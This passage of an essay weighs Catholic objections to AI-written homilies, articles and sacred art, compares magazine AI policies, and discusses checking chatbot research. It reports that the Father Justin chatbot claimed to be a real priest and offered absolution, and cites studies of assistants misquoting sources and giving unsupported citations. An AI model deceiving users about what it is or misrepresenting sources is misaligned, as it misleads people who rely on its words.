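Evidence from inside the models is more relevant. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responded to the encyclical by describing "evidence of introspection" in models, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. A University of Vienna blog quotes him and criticises the language as anthropomorphic. The word "functionally" leaves the main question open, because a state could affect a model's answers as grief would without the model feeling anything. If future models did understand in Leo's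 sense, the argument would not apply to them, but it would still apply to the models publishers use today.

The sceptic in the *Catholic Insight* debate says that a model no more translates a text by itself than a hammer builds a house. This comparison is risky for opponents of AI writing, because if AI is only a hammer, the priest who uses it is the author of the homily and no machine has replaced anybody. The Vatican's remark that AI is "an extension of human power", which Wooden (2025) quotes in *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, could lead to the same conclusion. The better reply is that a carpenter decides where each nail goes, while someone who asks for a homily on St Francis and receives 800 words has chosen the subject but none of the sentences.

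### The case from evangelization

Matthew Harvey Sanders, who founded and runs Longbeard, the company behind the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, argues that avoiding AI can also do harm. In an interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), he compares AI to the printing press and says that Catholics have a "moral and spiritual obligation" to reach people with the tools of their day, as the saints did. He considers scepticism healthy as discernment but harmful "when it turns into absence". He argues that banning the tools only drives people to personal AI accounts that nobody in the Church can see or shape. Sanders sells Catholic AI products, and Longbeard has for many years sponsored *Crux*, which published the interview. These interests are a reason to discount his enthusiasm a little, but his argument could still be right.

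Printing presses multiplied what people had already written, so comparing AI to them supports using AI to distribute Catholic writing but does little to justify having AI write it. The point about bans is stronger, but it concerns ordinary people with questions, who will ask a chatbot regardless of what Catholic magazines print. It supports building a reliable Catholic chatbot but gives little reason to fill a magazine with AI articles.

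Benefits also don't disprove an inherent harm. Even if chatbots brought a million people to the faith, each conversation might still have lacked something a human would have given. Sanders's argument shows at most that this loss can be worth accepting, as with the amputation. That limits what follows from the clause but doesn't refute its claim that the harm is inherent.

Sanders even comes close to agreeing with Cameli in some cases. Shiner reports that Sanders sees three main problems for the Church: the models' false affection, dependence on systems whose built-in worldview may differ from the Church's, and forgery. Worrying about false affection only makes sense if some conversations should be with a person. Sanders would also like the Vatican's new commission on AI, which Leo approved in May 2026, to help set up a benchmark for how faithful models are to Church teaching. The benchmark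 could be very useful, but it would measure accuracy, and Cameli objects even to AI homilies that are perfectly accurate.

*What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, is a more direct challenge. It credits language models with encouraging human expression and calls them "the anti-Babel" because they respond to people in their own natural language. A catechist who has a great deal to say but can write very little English may express more of her own mind with a chatbot than she could alone, even though many of the words come from the machine. Mirus and Clark could reply that this isn't substitution, but then "substitute" has to mean something narrower than supplying the words.

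### An accurate answer that helps a reader

Suppose a man who is preparing to join the Church wants to know why Catholics pray for the dead. He finds a 200-word answer on a diocesan website. AI wrote it, and a theologian checked it against the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. The website discloses both facts in a label. After reading the answer, the man understands the doctrine.

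Everything has gone well in this case, so any remaining harm must come from replacing human thought with AI in itself, and it is hard to find any. The reader wanted an explanation and got a correct one. Nobody pretended to be sharing their faith with him, and the theologian takes responsibility for the text. Morin writes that a parent who teaches the faith imperfectly but with love "offers more" than an AI trained on Catholic principles. That seems right, but something can offer less than a loving parent without doing harm, as a printed catechism does.

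A defender of the clause could say that the diocese deprived the man of a human teacher. He may well have lost something if the diocese had dismissed a catechist to save money, but he lost nothing if the page would otherwise have been blank. A harm that depends on what else was available is not inherent to the act. This case is therefore a counterexample to the clause as it stands, because the clause calls the harm inherent and makes no exception for plain information.

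### A homily from a human ghostwriter

Suppose a priest buys a homily from a freelance writer in another city, a devout Catholic who understands and believes what he has written, and reads it out as his own. Most of what Cameli and Morin say against AI homilies still applies. The priest has not handed on anything he contemplated himself. Jerusha Neal, who teaches preaching at Duke Divinity School, makes a similar complaint about AI in Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025). She says that a text generator can't truly know a congregation or deliver a sermon to them as an act of love, but the freelancer doesn't know the congregation either.

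So most of what is wrong with the AI homily is that the priest has put someone or something else in his own place, which has little to do with AI. In one way this helps Mirus and Clark, who also locate the harm in substitution. But Christians have long argued about borrowed sermons, and some have allowed them. In the fourth book of *On Christian Teaching*, St Augustine says that preachers who speak well but can't compose do nothing wrong if they memorise and deliver something that another person has written wisely. A priest who borrows a sermon can also pray over the words until he means them.

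He could perhaps do the same with an AI's words. Morin accepts the use of biblical commentaries because the priest still has to wrestle with them before the homily emerges from his own heart. He allows that a priest might use AI in that way, but adds, "I doubt it." He reasonably doubts that priests will do so under the pull of "power and comfort". Martínez-Bordiú (2026), in *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says*, reports that preparing homilies with AI appears to be spreading among some clergy. Overworked priests are unlikely to spend the time they save wrestling with the text. But this is a prediction about temptation, so it supports only a claim of potential harm.

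One remaining difference between the two homilies is that a believer wrote the freelancer's text, even if she isn't the one in the pulpit, and a parishioner who learned about her could write to thank her. The only people behind the AI text are the countless people whose writing was used to train the model, none of whom meant to say this to anyone. This is probably the best argument against AI in particular, but it is hard to say how much it should matter to parishioners, who in both cases think they are hearing their priest.

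### Father Justin and Magisterium AI

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, with an animated figure in clerical dress. Users soon reported that it had claimed to be a real priest and had offered them absolution. Within days Catholic Answers renamed the character Justin and removed its priestly clothes. Catholic World Report's *What place does AI have in ministry or the lay apostolate?* describes the launch as a catalyst for the discussion of AI in ministry.

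The original version of the chatbot fits the four-step argument almost perfectly, because Catholic Answers presented software as a priest talking to a believer. Its replies would have been defective even if a panel of theologians had approved each one. The chatbot had also already acted as a confessor, apparently by accident, although Morin writes that nobody is seriously proposing AI confessors.

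The repair is harder to reconcile with the clause. If conversation with a machine were harmful in itself, changing the title and the clothes would have achieved very little, since the software still talked to people in place of a human. Yet the change dealt with the worst of the problem, because users no longer had a reason to think they were speaking to a priest, and anyone who wanted absolution would know to look elsewhere.

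Magisterium AI, which The Catholic Herald calls the world's leading Catholic answer engine, has no priestly character to remove. Its name may lead some users to trust its answers more than they should, since "magisterium" is the Catholic word for the Church's teaching office. But a person who asks it what the Church teaches about cremation is using a reference tool, much like the man on the diocesan website. A widower who confides in it every night is using it in place of a friend or a pastor, and Sanders's warning about false affection applies to him. Whether the software is harmful can therefore depend on what a person needs from it.

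### A narrower claim

Some communication, such as homilies, conversion stories, letters of condolence and spiritual advice, matters mainly because a particular person gives something of themselves. When AI writes it in that person's place and the person adds nothing of their own, it loses what made it worth having, however good the words are. Disclosing this doesn't fully solve the problem. If a priest announced that a chatbot had written his homily and that he had only read it through once, he would deceive nobody, but the people who came to hear his faith would still not hear it. The harm is inherent because it remains even when everything else goes well.

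Sammons could probably accept that version, since he already keeps AI out of opinion writing for similar reasons. It would also give Mirus and Clark much of what they want, because a large share of Catholic publishing is opinion, devotion or testimony. To refuse AI for explainers, reference pages or an accurate, labelled life of St Francis, they would need other reasons, such as the risk of errors or the effect on writers who stop practising.

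## Where AI assistance becomes AI authorship

The case against AI homilies and conversion stories applies when AI has replaced the writer. But many writers use AI for only part of the job, such as finding a better verb or cutting 200 words. A publisher who wants to keep AI from writing articles therefore needs a way to tell when help has become authorship. A good way is to ask who chose the claims, who chose their order, and who chose the words.

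### Claims, order and words

A columnist working alone chooses a piece's claims, order and words. The claims include its judgements and examples, and the order includes how much space each point gets. AI can take over any one of the three and leave the rest to the columnist.

A piece is labeled AI-generated if a machine composed its sentences, but who composed the sentences isn't all that matters. If a bishop writes a pastoral letter in Spanish and software translates it into English, the software has chosen every English word, yet the letter still expresses the bishop's thought. If a columnist asks a chatbot what to think about fasting and writes up the answer in their own words, the opinion still came from the chatbot.

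Choosing sentences also differs from approving them, though only in degree. An editor who reads a chatbot's draft and finds nothing to object to has approved its sentences and is therefore responsible for them. But this is a weak kind of choice, because people approve plenty of sentences they would never have written. Someone who asks for ten versions of a sentence, rejects nine and reworks the tenth has done a good part of the choosing.

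### The pledge's conditions and clarifications

None of the rulings in the "conditions and clarifications" appear in the editor's note, the two quoted clauses or the podcast's description, so the pledge's position on most of the cases below is unknown.

The pledge presumably permits some uses of AI beyond checked research, such as running a spell-checker or using AI to transcribe an interview, because the quoted clause about harm describes background uses as only potentially harmful.

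The same clause lists "thought" separately from "expression". If Mirus and Clark mean the list literally, the pledge prohibits a columnist from taking an opinion on fasting from a chatbot, even if the columnist writes every word. That is more than the site's banner, "No AI writing!", suggests. The quoted clauses give almost no guidance on translation, headlines or rewriting.

Other Christians have disagreed about how much AI use such a pledge should rule out. The St. Dunstan Pledge asks preachers to give up AI at every stage of preparing a sermon. Theodramatist's *On AI and Ministry*, written partly in response, argues for a narrower rule, that AI should not write sermons, prayers or liturgies. A preacher who had AI suggest an outline would break the first rule but not necessarily the second.

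### Three published standards

*Crisis Magazine* has the shortest policy. Its *Submissions Guidelines* require a fully human-written article but allow AI for "tightening". Taken literally, these rules conflict a little, because tightening often means choosing different words. The sensible reading is that the author must write a complete article before using AI to tighten it. The guidelines contain no AI rule for outlines, translations, headlines or pictures.

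*U.S. Catholic*, which is connected with the Claretian Missionaries, a religious order, goes into much more detail. Besides its ban on AI-written articles and its disclosure rule for writers, it has rules for its own staff. Staff will not use AI for fact-checking or rely on it for editing, which the magazine calls an art that depends on a human eye. They may use it to generate story ideas and help with headlines, but the magazine tries to keep it out of the work in between. *Crisis* is more relaxed about that work, at least once a human draft exists.

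By contrast, members of the Catholic Media Association, a professional body for Catholic communicators in the United States and Canada, agree to disclose when they use AI to generate editorial or creative content. The association's *Fair Publishing Practices Code*, revised in 2025 to cover AI, also requires a person to oversee the material before publication, including checking its facts and sources. The code doesn't forbid AI-written articles, but the association describes it as a set of minimum standards, so a member magazine can adopt a stricter rule.

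Kerry Weber, president of the Catholic Media Association, seems to expect members to settle the details themselves. *Catholic Media Association releases new AI guidelines to keep 'human dignity' central* (Christian, 2025) reports her saying that publications should tell their audiences how they will and won't use AI. In *Leading with transparency and accountability when using AI*, the association's ethics committee likewise points members to both the Associated Press's strict policy and Reuters's more permissive one.

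The table compares these standards with the pledge. "Probably" marks an inference from the pledge's quoted clauses, and "no rule" means the published policy doesn't address the use directly.

| Use of AI | PAACCT | Crisis Magazine | U.S. Catholic | Catholic Media Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | Probably allows | Allows | Writers disclose any generative AI | No rule |
| Transcription | Probably allows | No rule | Writers disclose any generative AI | Allows, with human oversight |
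| Translation | Unknown | No rule | Writers disclose any generative AI | Allows, with human oversight |
| Headlines | Unknown | No rule | Allows, with human oversight | Allows, with disclosure |
| Outline | Unknown | No rule | Allows story ideas; writers disclose | Allows, with disclosure |
| Rewriting a human draft | Unknown | Allows tidying | Writers disclose; editors may reject | Allows, with disclosure |
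| Full AI draft, edited by a person | Prohibits | Prohibits | Prohibits | Allows, with disclosure and review |
| AI-generated illustration | Probably prohibits | No rule | Prohibits if AI alone made it, with an exception | Allows, with disclosure |

### Spell-checking and transcription

A spell-checker that turns "recieve" into "receive" corrects a word the writer has already chosen. Some grammar programs now also offer to rephrase whole sentences. Christianity Today (2026), an American evangelical magazine, lets its writers use ordinary spell-check but not Grammarly or the Copilot assistant in Microsoft Word. Catholic Climate Covenant's *AI Policy* lets people working for the organisation use Grammarly, provided they don't create content from scratch with it.

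Both rules are reasonable, because the same program can fix a comma or rewrite a paragraph. That is a problem for any list of approved brands, and a rule about what the software does to a sentence will last longer. The Covenant's list also includes Canva, Google and Microsoft, whose products now contain text and image generators.

Transcription is nearly as easy. The machine produces every word on the page, but it is only supposed to record what somebody has already said. *Christianity Today* allows AI transcription of interviews, videos and a writer's own dictation, as long as the writer checks the result. Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy*, written for academic authors, notes that people with disabilities may need generative AI for dictation.

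Transcription software can get a word wrong. If a bishop says he can't support a bill and the software transcribes "can't" as "can", the reporter will misquote him. Some tools also tidy speech into smooth sentences, and a reporter who puts those sentences in quotation marks is attributing words to the bishop that he never said. These problems are good reasons to listen to the recording again, but they don't make the software an author.

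### Translation and headlines

Machine translation shows that authorship can't be judged only by who chose the words. When software translates an article, it chooses nearly every word, but the original writer supplies the claims and mostly determines their order. It seems most accurate to call the result a human article in a machine translation, just as readers credit a foreign novel to the novelist and the English version to the translator.

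A translator still makes decisions that affect the meaning. The Spanish verb *esperar* can mean "to hope" or "to wait", and the right translation of a sentence about a widow who *espera* may depend on what the writer believes about her. Software will pick one, and an editor who reads no Spanish may never know there was a choice. So someone who knows both languages should check any text on doctrine. A poem is even harder to translate, because much of the poet's work is in the wording, and the translator has to compose new wording.

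The Open Library of Humanities judges a translated article by its quality, however it was translated. The Catholic Media Association's committee treats translation, like grammar and transcription, as part of editing under human oversight. *Crisis* and *U.S. Catholic* have no specific rule on translation. If a Mexican theologian wrote an essay in Spanish and sent *Crisis* a machine translation in English, the magazine would have to decide whether the author had "fully written" it. The essay would seem to fit the policy's purpose, since Sammons wants human opinions, but not its literal wording.

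Headlines are short, but writing them gives AI more freedom because it involves choosing what to emphasise. *U.S. Catholic* accepts AI help with headlines, as does Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which leaves the final choice to the science magazine's human editors. Christian reports that *The New York Times* also uses AI to help with headlines and translations, but not to write articles. Publications may be lenient about headlines partly because at many of them an editor writes the headline, so the byline was never a claim that the author wrote it.

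That reason covers authorship but not accuracy. A single word in a headline can change the meaning, as when a headline turned Leo's advice about preparing homilies into advice about writing them. An editor choosing among five AI headlines should therefore check them against the article, not just pick the liveliest.

### An AI outline

When AI writes the outline, it may shape the whole piece without supplying any of the published words. How much it shapes depends on the request. If a writer gives a chatbot six points and asks for a sensible sequence, the chatbot supplies only the order, but if the writer asks for the best argument for meatless Fridays and then writes up the answer, it supplies the claims as well.

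*Christianity Today* excludes AI from pitching, outlining, arguing and phrasing, which it regards as work for writers and their human editors. The magazine was responding to reports that a *New York Times* column was substantially the product of AI. The columnist said she hadn't pasted AI's language into her work, but she had used at least five AI programs for jobs such as staying on topic within a paragraph. Even if her denial is entirely true, it shows only that she chose the words herself.

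The *Crisis* policy has the opposite gap, since a column can comply with it and still miss its purpose. A columnist who works from an AI outline can truthfully claim to have written every sentence. But Sammons says that *Crisis* wants to publish the opinions of humans, and someone who got both the thesis and the reasons from a chatbot may not have held the opinion beforehand. The columnist could come to believe it sincerely, as people do with opinions from books and friends. Even so, readers of an opinion magazine would probably feel cheated if every columnist worked this way.

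The academic rule covers this case better. The Open Library of Humanities says that AI must not have generated an author's main argument wholesale. This concern mostly disappears for a plain explainer, such as an article on how a conclave works, because its writer is supposed to get the claims from elsewhere. The important thing there is that the account is correct and easy to follow.

### AI rewriting of a human draft

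Rewriting is the hardest case, and probably a common one. The author supplies the claims and perhaps their order, and AI supplies many of the sentences. The *Catholic Herald* writer who had ChatGPT turn rambling voice notes into prose did something like this.

*Crisis* allows AI assistance up to a point that nobody has defined. One workable reading of "tightening" is that AI may mostly delete. If it cuts a paragraph from 100 words to 70 and adds nothing, the author chose every word that remains, but once it replaces phrases, some of the wording is the AI's. Even deletions need checking, since cutting "some" from "some bishops" makes an accusation much broader.

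*U.S. Catholic* requires its writers to report AI editing, and its editors may reject an article that they feel involved "significant AI usage". This lets the editors treat a news brief differently from a memoir, but writers can't know in advance how much AI use the editors will consider significant.

The Catholic Media Association's rules for freelancers offer a useful comparison. An editor may correct a freelancer's style and grammar but may not make substantive changes without consent. If the edits significantly alter the style but keep the content, the editor should offer the freelancer the chance to withdraw the byline. The association evidently considers style part of what an author signs for, because otherwise a freelancer whose content was kept would have no reason to withdraw it.

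The comparison is limited because the freelance rule protects writers from editors. A writer who asks AI for a new style has consented to it, but the reader might object.

*Crisis* tells contributors that it may edit their submissions for style and content, and that it doesn't usually return them for final approval. A *Crisis* article can therefore contain sentences that its named author didn't see before publication. If it is acceptable for human editors to add them, it's fair to ask what is wrong with letting AI do the same.

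A signatory can consistently accept a demanding human editor and refuse an AI one, even if both would have produced the same sentence. Mirus and Clark are concerned with whether a person wrote the article, and an article heavily edited by a person was still written by people. Heavy editing of any kind does make the byline less accurate, because a byline tells readers which person wrote the article, but a rule against AI writing has a different purpose.

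How much a rewrite matters also depends on the piece. AI can rephrase the parking instructions for Holy Week without harm, but if it rephrases a man's account of how he came back to the faith, readers lose some of his testimony, because his way of telling it is part of that testimony. The safest practice for personal writing is to have AI point out problems, such as a confusing paragraph, and let the author fix them.

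### A full AI draft edited by a person

*Crisis* and *U.S. Catholic* would both normally refuse an article that AI drafted and a person edited. So would The Western Kentucky Catholic (2026), a diocesan newspaper, which gives the unusual reason that works created exclusively by AI can't be copyrighted. That is a legitimate concern for a publisher, but a weak basis for the rule, because readers are no worse off if anyone may reprint an article. It also applies less clearly to a draft that a person has reworked, since the editor's own contributions may qualify for copyright.

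The Catholic Media Association allows such drafts. Its ethics committee offers sample wording for a notice that a language model drafted portions of an article and that staff edited and fact-checked them. The committee made its samples in much the same way, having ChatGPT generate them and then, by its own account, substantially revising them. It was open about this use, which was sensible because readers don't look for a personal voice in a disclosure statement.

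Enough editing could in principle turn an AI draft into a human article. If an editor throws out half the claims, rearranges the rest and rewrites every sentence, very little of the AI's work is left. In practice, an editor who starts from 800 fluent words on St Joseph will tend to fix what is wrong with them and will seldom ask whether the article should have been about something else. By then AI has made the largest choices, and the editor may accept them without noticing. Writing a rough version first and using AI only afterwards avoids most of this problem.

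### Why a percentage won't settle it

The cases above show that the share of words AI changes is the wrong measure of authorship, though a numerical limit looks objective. If a magazine let AI change no more than a third of the words, it would have to reject a machine translation, which replaces nearly all of them but can leave the author's argument intact. The same rule would allow an AI outline that supplied the entire argument, because none of the published words would come from AI.

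A small edit can also change an article's meaning more than a large one. Removing the word "not" from a 700-word article changes about 0.14% of the text but can reverse what the author says about a bishop, while correcting fifty misspelled words changes about 7% and leaves the meaning unchanged.

The number also depends on whether the magazine measures AI's changes against the published article or the original draft. Suppose AI turns a loose 300-word draft into a 200-word article, keeping 150 of the author's words and adding 50 of its own. AI wrote 25% of the published article, which is comfortably within the limit, but it also cut 50% of the draft, which is well over the limit.

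The ethics committee recommends a better set of questions, from IBM Research's AI Attribution Toolkit. They cover how much AI contributed, what it contributed, who started the work, whether a person reviewed AI's part, and which model was used. A percentage can still be a useful warning. If a machine wrote 90% of the sentences in an original column, the author needs a very good explanation. Editors who rely on judgement may disagree about the same rewrite. A magazine can reduce such disagreement by publishing a few worked examples of what it accepts and rejects.

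### Images and sacred art

The test needs some changes for pictures. A parish secretary who types "St Francis preaching to the birds, watercolour" has chosen a subject and a medium. The software determines the saint's face, his posture, the birds, the light and every brushstroke. This is closer to commissioning a picture than to making one. An artist who generates hundreds of versions, combines parts of several and paints over the result has chosen much more.

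*U.S. Catholic* allows for this difference by refusing art created "solely" with AI, unless it serves a specific editorial purpose, such as illustrating an essay about AI. The magazine always discloses AI-generated art. It is stricter about photographs, because a photograph is evidence that something happened. It will never use AI to edit a news photo or generate a new photographic image, and it accepts no AI-generated images in advertisements. For editorial photos, it allows the AI tools in ordinary software to change a background or remove details for privacy. The Catholic Media Association's code is stricter about such edits, and says members should not add or remove content digitally and should label any manipulated image as a photo illustration.

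The pledge probably covers pictures too. Its name includes "content" as well as "text", the editor's note invites artists to sign, and the clause about harm mentions creativity. It is not known whether the clarifications exempt a drawing on a flyer.

AI pictures are already common in Catholic life. Voyage Comics' *Why Catholics should stop using AI-generated art* (2026) mentions book covers, images of saints on social media and an entire AI-generated comic-book Bible for sale on Amazon. In October 2026, *The Art Newspaper* published Yavuz's *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (2026), which answered the pope's criticisms. Two days later, *America* published Canta's *The Catholic case against A.I. art* (2026), which argued that something is lost when AI replaces human creativity.

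National Catholic Register's *AI ‘Art’ Has No Heart* argues against these pictures by citing the Catechism, which calls art a "distinctively human form of expression". By that definition, a picture that software composed isn't art, which is also roughly what Mirus argued in 2025. But this doesn't show that a parish may not use it. Parishes can also use clip art that expresses little, such as a pumpkin on a harvest supper poster.

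Opponents have a stronger case on sacred art. Word on Fire, the Catholic media organisation founded by Bishop Robert Barron, warns that algorithms may deprive people of "the personal encounter that sacred art invites". It appeals to St John of Damascus, who defended icons in the eighth century, and to the Second Council of Nicaea, which upheld them in 787.

These authorities establish that images matter, but they give less guidance on who should make them. The council taught that honour shown to an image passes to the person it represents. On that view, someone who prays before a picture of Christ encounters Christ, whoever made the picture. Icon painters traditionally follow inherited patterns, so an icon's holiness doesn't depend on originality. Many Catholics also pray before cheap copies printed by machine.

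A printed icon still reproduces an original that someone painted, often as an act of prayer, but there may be nobody who meant an AI icon as prayer. The same is lost when no believer composed a homily. The loss is greatest when making the work is supposed to be an act of faith, as with an altarpiece.

Crisis Magazine's *Is AI Sacred Art Actually Sacrilegious* argues that using AI to produce sacred art is sacrilege. The author admits to starting from a "gut feeling" and looking for an argument to support it. The Catechism defines sacrilege as profaning or treating unworthily the sacraments, other liturgical actions, or persons, things and places consecrated to God. That could cover an AI image made for use in worship, but it is hard to see how it covers a saint's picture on a bookmark.

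### The argument from small budgets

Canta concedes that AI art may be useful to parishes or publications on a budget. *Voyage Comics*, which has an obvious interest in paid work for illustrators, imagines a user saying, "It's cheap and saves me a ton of money." Such savings matter to a parish that struggles to heat its church.

An essay in the National Catholic Reporter replies that AI programs reduce the incentive to support artists in the Church, since there is less reason to commission a Catholic artist for the bulletin if a program can do the work. This is a good objection to a publisher who used to pay for covers, but a weaker one to a parish that never had the money, because no artist lost a commission there. The essay also complains that Catholics who use these programs take from artists when they could support them. That complaint applies whatever the parish's budget, because if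 AI companies wronged artists by training on their work without permission, a poor parish benefits from that wrong as much as a rich one.

Businesses have less of an excuse for using AI. Little Catholic Box, an American retailer, used AI-generated images for its popular saint trading cards, and customers strongly objected. The Blaze's *A Catholic company was using AI* (2026) reports that the company consulted human artists and then, after a message from the pope, decided to stop using AI whatever the cost. Because the company was selling devotional pictures, it could include an artist's fee in the price.

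The budget argument is also weaker than it looks for religious subjects, because a parish can already get excellent pictures for free. The works of Fra Angelico and Giotto are long out of copyright, and several major museums let anyone download and print their photographs of old paintings. A bulletin editor who needs an Annunciation by Friday can choose from hundreds of sincere works by human painters. The argument is stronger for something like a fish fry poster, which old paintings don't cover, though a parishioner's child might draw one for free.

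## Checking what AI says against other sources

The pledge requires signatories to check AI research before they publish it. This rule makes good sense for quotations, dates and doctrinal citations, where AI's mistakes are hard to spot and can mislead readers about what the Church teaches. It is stricter than it needs to be for minor facts, and one of its main terms is unclear.

### What the clause requires

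Signatories promise to verify that "non-AI-compromised sources" support "any and all research data provided by AI engines" if they make "positive use" of it in published work.

The words "any and all" leave no exception for small facts or for subjects the writer knows well. A columnist who gets the population of Assisi from a chatbot has to check it, just as they would a line from Augustine.

"Positive use" most likely means relying on the information as true, which slightly narrows the duty to corroborate it. A writer who asks a chatbot for ten facts about fasting and uses two has to check only those two. Someone who prints a chatbot's mistake as an example of a mistake doesn't have to corroborate it.

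Corroborating a statement means confirming it in a source independent of the one that supplied it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count, and asking a second chatbot is little better, since both may have learned the same error from the same texts.

The clause is less clear about things the writer already knows. An editor who learned at school that the Second Vatican Council opened in 1962 learns nothing new when a chatbot repeats the date. It seems reasonable to say that AI didn't "provide" that fact, so the clause doesn't apply. This reading would remove some of the work Sammons objects to, though a fact that merely sounds familiar would still need checking.

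### What "non-AI-compromised" could mean

Sammons reasonably says he isn't sure what "non-AI-compromised sources" means. He had presumably read the clarifications before he declined to sign, so they probably don't define the phrase plainly. It could mean at least three things. Suppose a chatbot tells a columnist that St Francis of Assisi said, "Preach the Gospel at all times. When necessary, use words."

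The phrase could mean a source that AI didn't write. The columnist would then need a page by a human author, which is easy to find because people were attributing the saying to Francis long before chatbots existed. But the attribution is almost certainly false, since the saying isn't in his writings or the early biographies. The columnist would have followed the rule and still printed the mistake. An AI-written page that explained the problem and linked to an edition of Francis's works wouldn't count.

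It could instead mean a source that the writer didn't find through AI. The columnist would have to use a library catalogue, an index or a knowledgeable friend. This makes some sense, because a chatbot asked to support a claim may name the three Church Fathers who agree with it and omit the four who don't. But a letter of Augustine contains the same words however the columnist found it. The rule would also be very hard to follow now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

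The third possibility is a source whose own evidence is independent of AI. The columnist then has to check where the source got its information. A human blogger who took the saying from a chatbot wouldn't qualify, and neither would a newspaper that relied on the blogger. An edition of Francis's writings would qualify, and searching it would show that the saying isn't there.

This last meaning can take the most work to apply, because a writer may have to trace a claim back through several pages. But it fits the word "compromised" best, and it is the only one of the three that matches the purpose of corroboration. It also implies that a writer should open the original document when there is one. For a papal quotation, that is usually the text on the Vatican's website.

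### How much of the web AI has written

If the phrase just means "not written by AI", a signatory has to know whether AI wrote each page, and that is getting harder. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. A writer checking recent news will mostly be reading these newer pages.

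Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report higher numbers in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages, from snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected statistically for human text that detectors wrongly flag and AI text that they miss. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI. Among English-language pages, the figure was 32.8%.

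The two teams used the same web archive and shared a detector, so the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages shows how much the result depends on method. The figures probably differ in part because the Pew team counted only pages with significant signs of AI and didn't correct for what the detector missed.

Both teams found large differences between kinds of site. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% for .com addresses, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. The Pew figures are lower but in much the same order. AI text was also less common on the sites that other important sites link to most (11.6%) than on the most obscure ones (27.5%). A university library's website is therefore a safer place to check a date than an unfamiliar devotional blog. Neither team measured Catholic sites separately, and .org covers both large dioceses and one-person ministries.

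AI-written text isn't necessarily false. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites that first appeared between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. They found no statistically significant link between the share of AI text in a month's sample and the rate of factual errors. This is a coarse test, with only 33 months to compare, and it can't show that any particular page is reliable. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a text is true because a human wrote it.

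They also found that the AI sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, which matters more for corroboration. If five pages agree about a saint because five publishers put the same question to similar chatbots, a writer who consults all five has in effect consulted one source. People copy each other too, as the St Francis saying shows, but AI makes this kind of false agreement much easier to produce.

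All this favours reading the phrase as a rule about evidence. A writer often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a web page, but can usually see whether the page cites a document and, if it does, read that document.

### The comparison with googling

Sammons mainly argues that people have researched with Google for years and only sometimes verified what they found. He would check his sources several times for a book, especially an academic one, but for an internet article or a podcast he generally trusts Google's results unless he has a reason not to. He asks why AI research should be any different.

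A traditional search leads to a published page, where the writer can see who published it and read what it says. A chatbot composes a new statement, which may not appear in any source, including the one it cites. To check, the writer has to open the cited page, but a traditional search also required opening a page. So for many claims the clause adds about one click to the research. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

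But some of the evidence supports Sammons. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did. A writer who replaced Google with a good chatbot might therefore have been less exposed to propaganda.

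That result may not carry over to Catholic research. Fact-checkers write about foreign propaganda, so a chatbot that searches the web can find their corrections. Probably nobody has published a correction of a slightly wrong date in the life of a minor saint.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse in the same experiment. This weakens the comparison with googling, because someone who reads only the top of the results page today is already relying on AI. The clause presumably applies to these summaries as well.

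Sammons could also fairly object that the clause singles out AI. A signatory could copy the St Francis saying from a human-written 2009 website without breaking the clause. Mirus and Clark could reply that writers already owe readers reasonable care about every fact, and that a pledge about AI needn't restate all the rules of journalism. Even so, it would be more consistent to ask for the original document whenever a quotation matters, wherever the writer found it.

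### Are hallucinations now rare?

Sammons also says that hallucinations, the false statements and invented sources that AI presents as fact, are "increasingly less common" and that he hasn't come across one in months. He is an experienced editor, so his impression carries some weight, but he also says that he doesn't verify every claim on subjects he knows, so he may have missed some errors.

Even if Sammons had properly checked 100 AI claims during those months and found them all correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 100 claims in a row would all be correct about one time in twenty.

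The largest international test of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited source didn't support. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

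An expert would catch some of the errors in that test but not others. Three of the assistants answered "Francis" at least once when asked "Who is the Pope?", though he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Sammons would have spotted that at once. But Perplexity reported a British union leader as saying that members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The meaning is the same, so even a reader who knew the dispute well would have found the quotation believable. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

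Knowing a subject therefore gives little protection against altered quotations, and may even make them easier to believe. This is the best reply to Sammons, because Catholic writing so often quotes popes, saints and councils.

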